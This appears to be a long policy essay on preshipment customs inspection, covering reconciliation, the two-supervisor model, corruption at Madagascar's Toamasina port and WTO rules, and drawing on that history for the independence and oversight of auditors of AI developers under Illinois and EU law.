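### Matching two sets of records

In reconciliation, the finance ministry compares the value and tariff class on each inspection report with those that customs accepted for the same goods, and asks for an explanation where they differ. Most contracts provided for this, but Dequiedt and colleagues write that few countries really did it.

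Matching reports to import declarations was hard because the company's computers often had no link to those of customs. Importers could also bring in the goods on one report a few at a time. If a report covers 500 pumps and the importer declares 200 in March and 200 in May, neither declaration matches the report. The ministry has to add up the declarations, then find out whether the last 100 pumps are still at the factory or the importer brought them in without paying duty.

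The inspection companies published figures on their own corrections and compared them with customs data where they could, but they had an interest in the result. Mauritania's arrangement was better because the finance minister's own office compared the company's data with customs data. Governments that reconciled the records did so only at intervals and long after the goods had cleared. The ministries often ignored the results and very rarely acted on them.

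Dequiedt and colleagues recommend that the contract set out how and how often the government will reconcile the records, and what happens to whichever side is at fault. If the company has certified too high a value, for instance, it should return the excess fee and pay a fine. The fine would have to provide most of the deterrent, because a company whose fee is 1 percent of the value it certifies would have only $200 to return if it certified $120,000 instead of $100,000.

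In its note, the World Bank treated reconciliation by the finance ministry as the minimum for a useful programme and warned that inspection is "no substitute for comprehensive reform" of customs. The Bank considered inspection second best to reducing the motive for false invoices, by lowering tariffs and relaxing currency controls, and building a customs service that could do its own checks. It acknowledged that such changes take years, while a government that depends on import duties needs the money now. It therefore wanted governments to plan how they would phase out the inspectors, ideally before signing the contract. A number of countries had used inspection for more than ten years without modernising customs.

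### The Philippines and Kenya

Lenders long regarded the Philippines as a success. The economist Noel Johnson, whom Mikuriya cites, attributed this partly to reconciliation after the goods had cleared. Philippine customs also used the inspections to save time. Officers treated a full container as already examined if it had been inspected abroad and arrived sealed. Between April and November 1992, the share of containers released within 48 hours rose from 10.3 to 26 percent. But smugglers reportedly opened containers after the inspection and replaced the goods, and officers who no longer looked inside would have been less likely to notice.

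Importers could appeal to a joint committee of customs and SGS, and take their goods in the meantime if they left a cash bond or bank guarantee. They filed 24,344 appeals between 1993 and 1998, and the committee resolved about 24,000. American trade officials complained that SGS's representatives were judging complaints about SGS. Although the committee was not set up to train customs officers, observers thought the officers learned more about valuation from arguing over real cases there than from SGS's training.

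In 1997, a customs study group estimated that ending inspection would cost the government 2 billion pesos a year after fees, about 2 percent of customs revenue. It based this on the difference between SGS's values and the invoices, which measures what the reports were worth if customs charged duty on SGS's values every time. The group would also have needed the receipts to find out whether customs did. Critics in the government said the company's data did not prove its case.

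When the contract ended in 2000, customs had to start building its own price database. Guillermo Parayno, a former customs commissioner, concluded that customs should have owned the price data and that the contract should have specified how to measure SGS's performance. He also regretted that the legislature had refused to raise customs salaries. Nearly half the staff earned less than the poverty line for a family of six, so they had little reason to refuse bribes, regardless of what was in the inspection reports.

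Kenya made the reports hard to ignore under its customs contracts. Customs officers usually charged duty on the value in the report. Importers whose goods arrived without a report had to pay for an inspection at the port, which cost 15 percent instead of the usual import fee of 2.75 percent. In 1995, Kenya also moved customs into a new revenue authority, which could hire and dismiss its own staff. The authority kept 1.5 percent of what it collected, plus a bonus for beating its target, and could pay better salaries. Kenya eventually phased out inspection as its own officers took over the work.

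Mikuriya found mixed benefits in the four countries he studied. He concluded that only governments that also made serious efforts to reform customs directly managed to improve it and stop using the inspectors. Four countries are too few to separate the effect of reform from that of a stable government. The Philippines, for example, had eight customs commissioners in the eight years after 1998, and new ones tended to restart the reforms.

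### A model with two supervisors

Dequiedt and colleagues worked out in 2012 how a government should use a private inspector alongside its own customs service. In their model, the importer knows what the goods are worth but the government does not. The customs service and the inspection company can each find out more than the government can, but the importer may try to bribe either of them. The government does best when it uses each to keep the other honest.

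A hypothetical example shows why this can work. The importer of the machine parts would save $8,000 by declaring the false value. If customs is the only supervisor and the government pays an officer $5,000 for exposing such a fraud, the importer can offer the officer $6,000 to keep quiet and still save $2,000.

Now the government adds the inspection company as a second supervisor. It offers either supervisor $5,000 for exposing a false value that the other has approved, and fines the one who approved it $5,000. The importer now has to bribe both to get a false value through. Each will want at least $5,000, since each could earn that by exposing the other, so the bribes would total at least $10,000, which is more than the fraud is worth. If both supervisors report honestly, the government never has to pay a reward.

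The fine also prevents the supervisors from staging a disagreement in which one approves a false value, the other exposes it, and they split the reward.

A government cannot tell from conflicting reports alone who is lying, so in this example it would have to open the container or look up comparable prices before it paid anyone. If it always believed the higher value, the company could collect rewards by inventing underinvoicing, and if it always believed customs, it would have no use for the company.

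The scheme also fails if the supervisors trust each other. They could agree to take $3,000 apiece, leaving the importer a gain of $2,000. Each would be tempted to betray the other for $5,000, but people who expect to work together for years may well keep the deal. A fixed reward is also too small for a large fraud, because an importer with $50,000 at stake could easily outbid it.

Dequiedt and colleagues assume that the government wants the revenue for the public and can supervise the contract. They advise very corrupt countries to reform customs first, or to put a private company in charge of it temporarily, as Mozambique did in 1996 and Angola in 2001. The history of inspection fits poorly with this advice, because governments with more corrupt bureaucracies were more likely to hire inspectors.

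### Fighting corruption and modernising customs

In the working-paper version of their model, Dequiedt and colleagues state that using the same inspection programme to fight corruption and to modernise customs is "inconsistent". The two aims require opposite answers on whether customs officers should see the company's report before making their own decision.

An honest officer who lacks information should see the inspection company's report. If the company values a shipment of machine parts at $100,000 and the invoice lists $60,000, the officer knows which container to open. But a corrupt officer who sees the report also learns which false invoices the company can expose. He can refuse a bribe on that shipment and take one on a shipment where the company missed the fraud. To catch him, the ministry must withhold the report until he has recorded his own valuation.

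Modernisation also requires the company and the customs service to work closely together, and Dequiedt and colleagues warn that legitimate cooperation can quickly turn into collusion. Better equipment does not cure corruption, and they note that introducing computers only made some customs services more efficient at it.

They propose keeping the jobs separate, and the World Bank likewise suggested hiring a different company to modernise customs. A ministry might also get some of both benefits from one inspector by releasing reports to customs for most shipments and withholding them for a random sample. Officers would have the information they need for most of their work, but could not be sure which of their decisions the ministry could check. This would work only if someone in the ministry did the checking.

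### Better information for inspectors in Madagascar

Madagascar phased out traditional preshipment inspection and ended it in 2007. Its customs service later took advice from GasyNet, a public-private partnership outside customs that analyses risks and supplies computer systems and equipment. Two studies there offer unusually detailed evidence on what customs officers do with outside help.

*Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* (Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues, 2020) examined GasyNet's valuation advice, a detailed report on what each item in a shipment should cost. GasyNet wrote these reports for only some high-risk declarations, which it did not choose at random. The economists therefore used an instrumental variable based on differences between ports in how often declarations with the same risk score received advice.

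They also ran a randomised trial between October 2018 and February 2019, using information from inside the customs service. Its risk unit wrote detailed comments on the value of randomly chosen high-risk declarations. Another random group was marked for later review, so inspectors knew that someone would check their decisions but had no new information about the goods.

| What the inspector received | Chosen at random? | Change in fraud findings | Change in tax collected |
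|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation advice from GasyNet | No | +21.7 percentage points | +5.2 percentage points |
| Detailed comments from the risk unit | Yes | +3.1 percentage points | +1 percentage point |
| A notice of later review | Yes | No detectable change | No detectable change |

The figures for detailed comments apply to declarations on which GasyNet gave no advice. Only comments with specific figures, such as prices or references to past shipments, made a significant difference.

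The extra revenue from GasyNet's advice was small compared with the apparent fraud. Importers' declared values were on average 37 percent below GasyNet's. On a shipment with that shortfall, full correction would have raised the tax by about 59 percent. When more than $10,000 in tax was due, inspectors were less likely to report fraud than on smaller shipments with similar undervaluation. They also made smaller corrections and cleared the goods faster. Chalendard and colleagues would have expected the opposite from honest inspectors.

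Inspectors were already rewarded for finding fraud, because they received 5 to 20 percent of the fines they issued. On a large shipment, an importer could presumably offer a bribe worth more than the inspector's share of the fine. Fear of punishment did not offset this incentive, since only 6 percent of inspectors believed that customs punished unethical behaviour appropriately.

This may also be why the notice of later review led inspectors to scan more shipments but not to find more fraud. The trial followed a period of strikes and coincided with a presidential election, so inspectors may have expected new bosses who would not follow up. The result is therefore weak evidence against monitoring in a service that does punish people. The economists also heard a few complaints that inspectors used the new information to extort more from importers, but they could not measure whether this happened.

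### The assignment of cases at Toamasina

Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2020), in *Technology (Ab)use and Corruption in Customs*, studied how inspectors at Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, got their cases. A computer was supposed to give each new declaration to the inspector on duty with the fewest waiting, so that brokers, who handle importers' paperwork, couldn't pick a friendly inspector.

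The port had about 17 inspectors, so a typical one should have handled roughly 6 percent of each broker's declarations. If an inspector handled 20 percent of one broker's, somebody had probably interfered. The economists flagged an inspector-broker pair when the inspector's share was more than five percentage points above expected and very unlikely to be due to chance. Between January 2015 and November 2017, 9.7 percent of declarations came from such pairs. One inspector complained, "I never get the good declarations." The flagged declarations tended to have higher tax rates and suspiciously low prices, yet inspectors cleared them faster and found fraud in them less often.

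Chalendard and colleagues concluded that brokers were bribing the customs computer staff, the port manager or both. They estimated that the suspect declarations would have brought in 27 percent more tax without the interference. In *Corruption in Customs*, the version published in 2023, they put the loss at about 3 percent of all taxes collected.

In response to these findings, Madagascar's customs managers punished several inspectors, suspended the head of the computer department and, on 18 November 2017, handed the assignment of cases to GasyNet. The suspicious pairings almost disappeared.

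Within months of GasyNet taking over the assignment of declarations to inspectors, customs staff were bypassing it. GasyNet could assign only the declarations that the customs computer sent it, and staff withheld 7.2 percent of them by switching off the transfer for short periods. A disproportionate number of these went to inspectors whom the same brokers had favoured before the reform. GasyNet discovered this in November 2018, a year after it took over, through a simple reconciliation of its own daily list with the list of goods that had cleared customs.

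The economists did not observe bribes directly, but the alternative explanations are weak. If inspectors had simply specialised in certain brokers' goods, customs staff would have had no reason to hide declarations from GasyNet. GasyNet did its own work honestly, as far as the data show, but customs staff defeated it by controlling what reached it.

### Who must act on an AI audit?

The customs record suggests asking, before an AI audit begins, who will receive the report and who has to act on it by when.

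Under the Illinois law, the developer receives the report on its own conduct. The 30-day deadline applies only to releasing the report, so a developer could meet it without fixing anything. The attorney general can sue, but an office with the power to act may still leave a report unused, as many finance ministries did.

The recipient must also be able to evaluate the reports. New York City's consumer department reviewed employers' hiring-software audits and missed nearly all the potential violations that the State Comptroller's staff found at the same companies. The department had the information but lacked the expertise and money to use it well.

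A regulator could avoid some of this by keeping a list of findings, with the dates on which the auditor reported each one, the developer responded, and someone other than the developer confirmed the fix. It could then see which findings nobody had dealt with. Deadlines for fixes should depend on the danger. A missing test record might wait until the next release, but a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon should be fixed in less than a month.

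The list would have to record each weakness across successive models, because the same weakness can appear in several versions, just as one inspection report could cover goods in several customs declarations. A developer might close a finding by withdrawing the version the auditor tested, even though its successor has the same weakness. Developers also replace models so often that a yearly report may describe one that customers no longer use, much as Kenya's early inspection reports arrived after the goods.

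Sending the report to more people would make it harder to suppress. After an unfavorable audit, insurers could refuse cover and business customers could delay a purchase without waiting for the state to act. But they would see only the redacted copy, which might leave out the information they need.

### Would a second auditor help?

The two-supervisor model is relevant to having a second AI auditor check the first only if somebody other than the developer appoints the auditors and decides what they earn. In the model, the supervisors answer to a government that wants the truth. A developer that hired both auditors would be like an importer choosing both supervisors. The developer could drop whichever auditor found more problems, so the two would compete to please it. A company's internal safety team can't replace the second supervisor either, because it also works for the developer.

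Even then, rewards for exposing the other auditor's mistakes would suit only findings that a third team can check, such as test results. If the rewards also covered judgments of acceptable risk, they would encourage the auditors to invent disputes that nobody could settle. Random re-checks like those in Gujarat would also cost less than two full audits.

Re-checks can, however, slow down the original inspections. Mexico hired companies to inspect a small share of goods again after customs had finished with them. Mikuriya reports that customs officers then took much longer over their own inspections because they feared being caught in an irregularity. An AI auditor who expects a re-check may spend weeks documenting trivial points, especially if a small omission carries the same penalty as a serious one.

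The small number of qualified auditors is a harder problem to solve. If a regulator drew pairs at random from four firms, each firm would work with any given rival on a third of its audits. The firms would soon know each other well enough to go easy on each other. The regulator could bring in academics or government testers for the repeat work, so that the same firms were not always checking one another.

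The regulator would also face the conflict that Dequiedt and colleagues found in customs. A developer's safety staff need to see an auditor's results early to fix the model. But if the developer knows which tests the auditor will repeat, it can prepare for those and neglect the rest. The developer should therefore record its own results before it learns which tests the auditor will repeat, and then see the auditor's results as soon as they are ready. An immediate danger would justify telling the developer sooner.

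Finally, somebody outside the developer would need a complete list of its models, including those it uses only internally. At Toamasina, GasyNet's random assignment had no effect on declarations that never reached it. Similarly, if a regulator chooses models for re-checking from a list supplied by the developer, the developer could leave some off, and the regulator could miss them unless it compares the list with a separate record, such as the developer's logs of computing use.

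## The rules imposed on inspection companies, compared with those for AI auditors

Governments had been hiring inspection companies for about thirty years before they agreed on international rules for them. The WTO agreement that took effect in 1995 mostly protects exporters from inspectors and does little to protect the client country's taxpayers from a careless inspector or a corrupt contract. A later treaty barred governments from requiring preshipment inspection to value or classify goods. Illinois and the European Union have since adopted stricter conflict-of-interest rules for auditors of technology companies, but both let the audited company choose its auditor.

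### What an inspector may ask, and how long it may take

Under the WTO agreement, inspection companies must use objective criteria and apply them equally to all exporters. When an exporter first makes contact, the company must list the information it will need. On request, it must also explain the relevant laws, its procedures for checking goods and prices, and the exporter's rights. Once the two sides have arranged an inspection date, the company cannot add requirements for that shipment except in certain emergencies.

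Articles 2.9 to 2.13 protect business secrets. The company must treat what it learns from an exporter as confidential unless the information is already public. It may share secrets with the client government, but only as far as payment, customs, import licensing or currency control normally requires. It may not ask for:

- details of patented, licensed or secret manufacturing processes
- unpublished technical data, beyond what is needed to show that the goods meet technical standards
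- internal prices, including manufacturing costs
- profits
- the exporter's contracts with its own suppliers, unless the company cannot do the inspection without them.

An exporter may volunteer any of this information. The pump factory in the earlier example could defend its price by showing what its special seals cost, but the inspector could not demand that figure.

A similar list would be harder to write for AI, because an auditor may need to examine how a developer trained its model. An inspector could usually judge the price of a pump without knowing how the factory made it.

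After the inspection, once the exporter has sent the final documents, Article 2.16 gives the company five working days to issue a Clean Report of Findings or explain in writing why it will not. The exporter can then reply and ask for another inspection. The agreement does not treat silence as approval, so if the company misses the deadline, the exporter still has no report to show the bank.

An exporter can also ask for a price check before the physical inspection. If the company accepts the price, it cannot reject it later, as long as the goods match the documents. An AI auditor could not safely make such a promise, because developers keep changing their models after release. Brundage and colleagues instead want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when a key assumption behind them no longer holds.

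Article 2.14 requires procedures to avoid three kinds of conflict of interest. The first arises when an inspection company checks the shipments of a related business, such as a factory it partly owns. The second arises from its ties to any other organisation, including exporters whose goods it inspects. The third is between its inspectors and the divisions that do other work. SGS had the third kind when one part of the company had an exporter as a commercial client and another part checked that exporter's prices for a government.

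### Why the duties fall on client governments

The agreement places these duties on "user members", the governments that hire inspection companies or require their use, rather than directly on the companies. Nearly every duty begins with the words "User Members shall ensure". Only governments and customs territories can join the WTO, so the agreement could bind private companies only through them. A client government could also enforce the rules by putting them in its contract and ending the contract if the company broke them.

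This works only if the client government is willing and able to enforce the rules. Paraguay had left SGS's invoices unpaid for years, so it could not credibly threaten to withhold payment over a late report. A government might also be content with an inspector that harassed foreign exporters, especially if the harassment brought prices down. The exporter's own government could then ask for consultations with the client government, but few governments would start a trade dispute over one shipment.

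The conflict clause has an exception for the government bodies that hired the company or required the inspections. Without some exception, the clause would have made the contracts impossible, because every inspection company had a financial tie to its client. But the exception covers much more than the inspection fee. It also covers the free training, equipment and consultants that SGS had to give Philippine customs, and a company's dependence on its client when its contract is about to expire.

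The exception probably does not cover secret commissions to a minister's family, such as those a Swiss magistrate described in Pakistan. An offshore company is not a government body, so payments to one arguably fall under the second kind of conflict. But under the agreement, the Pakistani government, which the minister led, would have been responsible for ensuring that the inspection companies had procedures to prevent such payments.

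### Whose complaints shaped the agreement

The agreement closely follows the complaints that exporters made in the 1980s, most of which appear in the American investigation of 1987.

| Exporters' complaint | Rule in the agreement |
|---|---|
| Inspectors asked for product formulas and tried to limit profits | They may not ask about secret processes or profits |
| Inspection companies had no clear duty to keep secrets | They must treat information as confidential |
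| Nobody explained how the company set its price range | The company must disclose its criteria for checking prices |
| Price disputes came to light after loading | The exporter can get a binding price check in advance |
| Inspection caused delays averaging 20 days | The company has five working days after the inspection and final documents |
| Inspectors failed to arrive on the agreed day | They must keep the date unless both sides change it or something outside the company's control prevents it |
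| Inspection was expensive for small shipments | Governments must normally exempt shipments below a minimum value |

The last rule required the kind of exemption that Philippine importers had exploited by splitting their orders. The negotiators partly addressed this by excluding part shipments from the exemption. An inspector can therefore check a $400 consignment if somebody notices that it belongs to a $40,000 order.

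The agreement also benefited client countries. It recognises that developing countries may need preshipment inspection, which made it harder for exporting countries to ban the practice, as some members of Congress had wanted. It requires exporting countries to offer technical assistance on request. But it does not require a client government to hold a tender, publish the inspection company's fee, measure its performance or compare its reports with the duty collected.

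The countries that relied on inspection had more at stake in these matters than the exporting countries did. Preshipment inspection covered only about 2 percent of world trade, according to a 1995 World Bank paper cited by Rome. But the sub-Saharan countries that used it accounted for nearly half of the region's trade, excluding South Africa, largely because they included Nigeria.

WTO members did not regard contract awards as entirely outside their business. Their working party later discussed whether to recommend competitive bidding, but failed to agree. That discussion weakens a defense that supporters of the agreement could offer, that the WTO governs how countries treat one another's traders and that a government which overpays its inspector mainly hurts its own citizens.

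### The industry's own code

The inspection companies also had rules of their own. They belonged to the International Federation of Inspection Agencies (IFIA), which Bureau Veritas helped to found, according to its *Pre-Shipment Inspection (PSI)*. The federation's more than 50 international member companies voluntarily agreed to follow its codes of practice, according to Engineering News' *Global Compliance*. A federation representative told the magazine that this gave members a reputation for reliability.

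In December 2018, IFIA merged with another industry body to form the TIC Council, which represents companies that test, inspect and certify products. The Council published a compliance code the same month. Cotecna (2019) based its own ethics code on this one and promised to put ethics "above all commercial considerations". Cotecna's external auditors check its ethics programme every year, and the results go to the Council.

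The yearly check gives an outsider a reason to examine the company, and the Council may learn of problems that a client government would miss. But the company's own auditors do the checking, much as polluting factories in Gujarat hired the firms that measured their emissions. Checking a programme's training records and reporting lines is also unlikely to uncover a deliberately hidden payment. A trade body also has to discipline the companies whose interests it promotes. IFIA, for instance, represented the inspection companies in the WTO's dispute procedure.

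### The end of compulsory customs inspection

The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, concluded in 2013 and in force since 2017, went much further than the 1994 agreement. Article 10.5, reproduced in the WTO's *Measure 10.5*, forbids members to require preshipment inspection "in relation to tariff classification and customs valuation". Members may still require other kinds of inspection, such as checks of quality or quantity, but the article encourages them not to add new requirements.

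The article does not state its reasons, but the objections to preshipment inspection were old. UN/CEFACT (1999), a United Nations body that works to simplify trade procedures, noted that in the early 1980s a UN working party had recommended discouraging it. Inspection abroad added a second check to the one at the port, with its own costs and delays. Customs services had also learned little about valuation from the companies that did it for them. The Trade Facilitation Agreement was meant to speed up trade, so an inspection requirement that was supposed to last only until customs services could do the work themselves was an obvious target.

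Freight News' *Members advance work on 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement* (2026) reports that developing countries set their own timetables for the agreement according to their priorities and abilities, with technical assistance. A country could postpone a measure or make it conditional on receiving help. This was sensible for a government that depended on import duties and whose officers could not yet value goods themselves. The ban may therefore not yet apply in every member country.

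Preshipment inspection was already declining before Article 10.5. Most traditional contracts had ended by 2008, as customs agencies began to buy other services. In destination inspection, the company studies the papers before the goods arrive, advises on their value and tariff class, and identifies risky shipments for customs to examine. Some companies also supply or operate scanners. A scan can show that a container holds bricks instead of cloth, but not whether the importer paid $150 or $240 for each pump.

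Other companies check whether products meet the importing country's safety and quality standards. TÜV Rheinland's *Government Inspections and International Trade* offers governments this service, which Article 10.5 still allows because it does not concern duty. Preshipment valuation has not quite disappeared. Bureau Veritas still describes a programme in which it assigns goods a value and tariff code before shipment, so that any shortfall in the duty collected can be investigated.

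The move to destination inspection weakened the rules as well. The 1994 agreement covers only inspections in the exporting country. If a company gives the same opinion on a price after the goods arrive in the importing country, the agreement's rules on conflicts of interest, confidential information and delays do not apply.

### The WTO's 2026 discussions

The WTO's Committee on Customs Valuation has reviewed the 1994 agreement since a 1999 decision, according to the US Trade Representative's page *Preshipment inspection*. Freight News' *Committee reviews customs value notifications, outlines efforts to enhance transparency* reported that the committee returned to the subject in 2026, after agreeing to hold information sessions on how inspection now works and to discuss the Independent Entity, which handles exporters' disputes.

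The committee launched its seventh three-yearly review of the agreement on 20 November 2026, according to the WTO. Under the agreement's timetable, that review was due at the end of 2014. The committee's chair, Christiane Daleiden Distefano of Luxembourg, asked members for proposals to revise the Independent Entity. These are due by 26 February 2027, as are members' reports on whether they use preshipment inspection.

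The committee also invited the chairs of the committees on trade facilitation, product standards, and food and plant safety to explain how their agreements relate to preshipment inspection. This could help clarify which rules apply now that many inspections concern safety. But the talks are at an early stage. WTO staff will first prepare a factual report for the committee's next meeting, and the committee plans to meet in May and November 2027.

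120 members have submitted notifications about preshipment inspection, counting the European Union's countries as one. That is a good response, but over thirty years after the agreement took effect, the committee still has to ask who uses the practice. Entries in a public register of AI audits are likely to go out of date too, unless somebody has a duty to check them.

### How Illinois and the European Union regulate auditors

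Illinois legislators changed the audit clause of SB 315 several times before it passed. On 13 May 2026, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his "next-door neighbor" from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Later amendments clarified who could do an audit, what it should cover and how it would protect proprietary information. TechNet, a technology industry group, still objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments.

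Lawmakers made the amendments in response to concerns from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency, the group Secure AI and the developer Anthropic, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. A company that will have to buy audits therefore had some influence on the rules for them, as exporters had on the rules for customs inspectors. This influence doesn't make the rules bad, and a developer may know better than a legislator which secrets a thief would want.

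The Illinois General Assembly barred any "financial interest" between auditor and developer but did not define the term. The term cannot include the audit fee, because then no one could be paid to do an audit. It presumably covers shares, but it is less clear whether it covers a consulting contract, shares owned by an auditor's employee, or free use of a developer's models, which METR accepts. The auditor must disclose its staff's conflicts, but the audit section does not ban them outright. The section also does not limit how many years an auditor may serve the same developer or require a waiting period before staff move between the two.

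The developer may impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor, and the audit section makes no exception for an auditor who discovers an immediate danger. DLA Piper (2026) found that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy of the audit report. The Act nevertheless exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom of information requests, so the legislators evidently thought that officials might obtain one.

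The EU's Digital Services Act has more detailed rules on auditor independence, though it regulates very large online platforms and search engines, not AI developers as such. Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires each platform to pay for an audit at least once a year. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the previous twelve months, and must promise not to do so for twelve months afterwards. It may audit the same platform for at most ten years in a row.

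The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) explains that these other services include advice on internal controls and even one-off tests of a platform's content moderation, but not ordinary financial audits. The platform must verify that the auditor is independent before hiring it. This legally requires the platform to look for conflicts of interest, but it also leaves the first judgment to the party that might benefit from a conflict.

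Brundage and colleagues propose adding an "auditor of auditors". It would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal to supervise the auditors of publicly traded companies. The AI version would be a nonprofit that set standards, subject to government approval, and inspected audits. It could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first, and could fine bad auditors or withdraw their accreditation.

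| | WTO agreement | Illinois act | EU Article 37 | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | No rule | Developer | Platform | Preferably not the developer directly |
| Financial ties | Procedures to avoid conflicts, except with the client government | No financial interest in either direction | No conflicts with the platform or connected companies | No direct shares for lead auditors; others disclose theirs |
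| Other services | Procedures to avoid conflicts between divisions | No specific rule | No related services for 12 months before and after | Strict separation from consulting |
| Length of service | No limit | No limit | Ten consecutive years | No fixed limit; waiting periods for staff who change sides |
| Fees that depend on the result | No rule | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Secrets | Some information is off limits | Access to all necessary material, under the developer's security rules | Confidentiality must not harm the audit or enforcement | Secure access, with outside mediation of disputes |
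| Who checks the checker | Client government | No dedicated body | Platform, before hiring | Independent oversight body |

The Illinois restrictions apply only to the annual audit. Developers must also describe in their safety frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the Act does not require those assessors to meet the auditor's independence rules. A firm that owned shares in a developer could not audit it, but could test its models and publish a favourable result. Whether the rules apply depends largely on what the law calls the service, as it did for customs companies that moved their work to the port of arrival.

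### Which customs failures the rules would have caught

A ban on result-based fees, like those in Illinois and the EU, would have prevented a common flaw in customs contracts. Under Paraguay's contract, for example, SGS earned more when it certified a higher value. With such a ban, the two sides would have had to agree on a flat fee or one based on something the inspector could not change, such as the number of shipments.

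The EU's limit on other services would have restricted an inspection company's commercial work for exporters whose prices it was checking. The WTO agreement required only procedures to manage this conflict of interest, and a company could have satisfied it by separating two departments on paper. The ten-year limit would have forced a change of company in the Philippines if one company had held the work for all thirteen years of inspection there. But it would have come far too late for Bangladesh, where the certified price of cardamom collapsed within five months.

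Bangladesh's importers could choose their inspector, and neither Illinois nor EU law would have prevented that. Both ban auditors from charging more for a favourable report, but a lenient firm can still win more customers. An oversight body could easily have caught the false cardamom prices by repeating a few valuations.

The EU has a useful rule against ignoring audit reports. If the audit opinion is not fully positive, the platform has one month from receiving the auditor's recommendations to adopt a report that says what it will do or justifies not following them. Customs services that ignored inspection reports seldom had to explain why. In Illinois, the auditor can recommend improvements, but the audit section does not require the developer to respond.

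None of the conflict-of-interest rules would have reliably exposed secret commissions like those alleged in Pakistan. The EU requires auditors to declare their interests and attach their contracts to the report, but people who pay bribes don't disclose them in such documents. Illinois and the EU avoid this form of the problem because no minister awards the audit contract, though an oversight body would bring officials back into the process.

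Brundage and colleagues suggest several safeguards against capture of the oversight body. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, its money would come from different sources, and many board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. No single minister could then control who got accredited. Decisions might be slower, though, since governments that disagree about AI could also disagree about whom to appoint. The customs agreement avoided this problem by leaving enforcement to each client government.

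### Can a small field afford strict independence?

Many of the people who know enough to audit an AI developer have worked for one, own shares in one or have recently tested a developer's models. Suppose six firms could audit a particular developer. If two tested its models last year, one gets a third of its income from the developer and one has only the developer's former employees to lead the work, strict conflict-of-interest rules could leave just two firms. Losing one more would create a monopoly.

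Brundage and colleagues share this concern even though they favour strict rules. They note that other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's income. If a firm worked only for frontier developers and each paid the same, it would need seven clients to keep each below 15 percent, and eleven to keep each below 10 percent. There may be too few developers for several audit firms to have that many clients each. They therefore suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors should also find customers outside frontier AI.

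Former employees pose another problem because they may still hold shares in the company. Shares in a private company are hard to sell at short notice, so an expert may be unable to remove the conflict even if willing to. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit but let others take part if they disclose their shares. This could let a recent employee work on a narrow technical question under someone else's direction. The EU is stricter. It lets several firms combine their expertise for one audit but requires each firm to be independent.

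Some independence rules exclude more experts than others. A ban on result-based fees excludes nobody who is willing to work for an ordinary fee. A ban on lead auditors holding shares excludes some people from one job. The EU's twelve-month rule would exclude many more experts if a regulator copied it for AI, because it could stop organisations that had tested a developer's models from auditing that developer. They would have to choose between testing and auditing, and some might prefer testing.

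A regulator could start with the less demanding rules and phase in the twelve-month limit as more firms entered the field, much as developing countries phased in Article 10.5. It should set the dates in advance, because existing auditors would have little reason to declare that the field was large enough. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academics to work on audits, which would increase the number of people available who have no stake in the developers. In the meantime, the regulator could publish its reason for any exception it allowed, so that readers of the audit could decide how much to trust the result.
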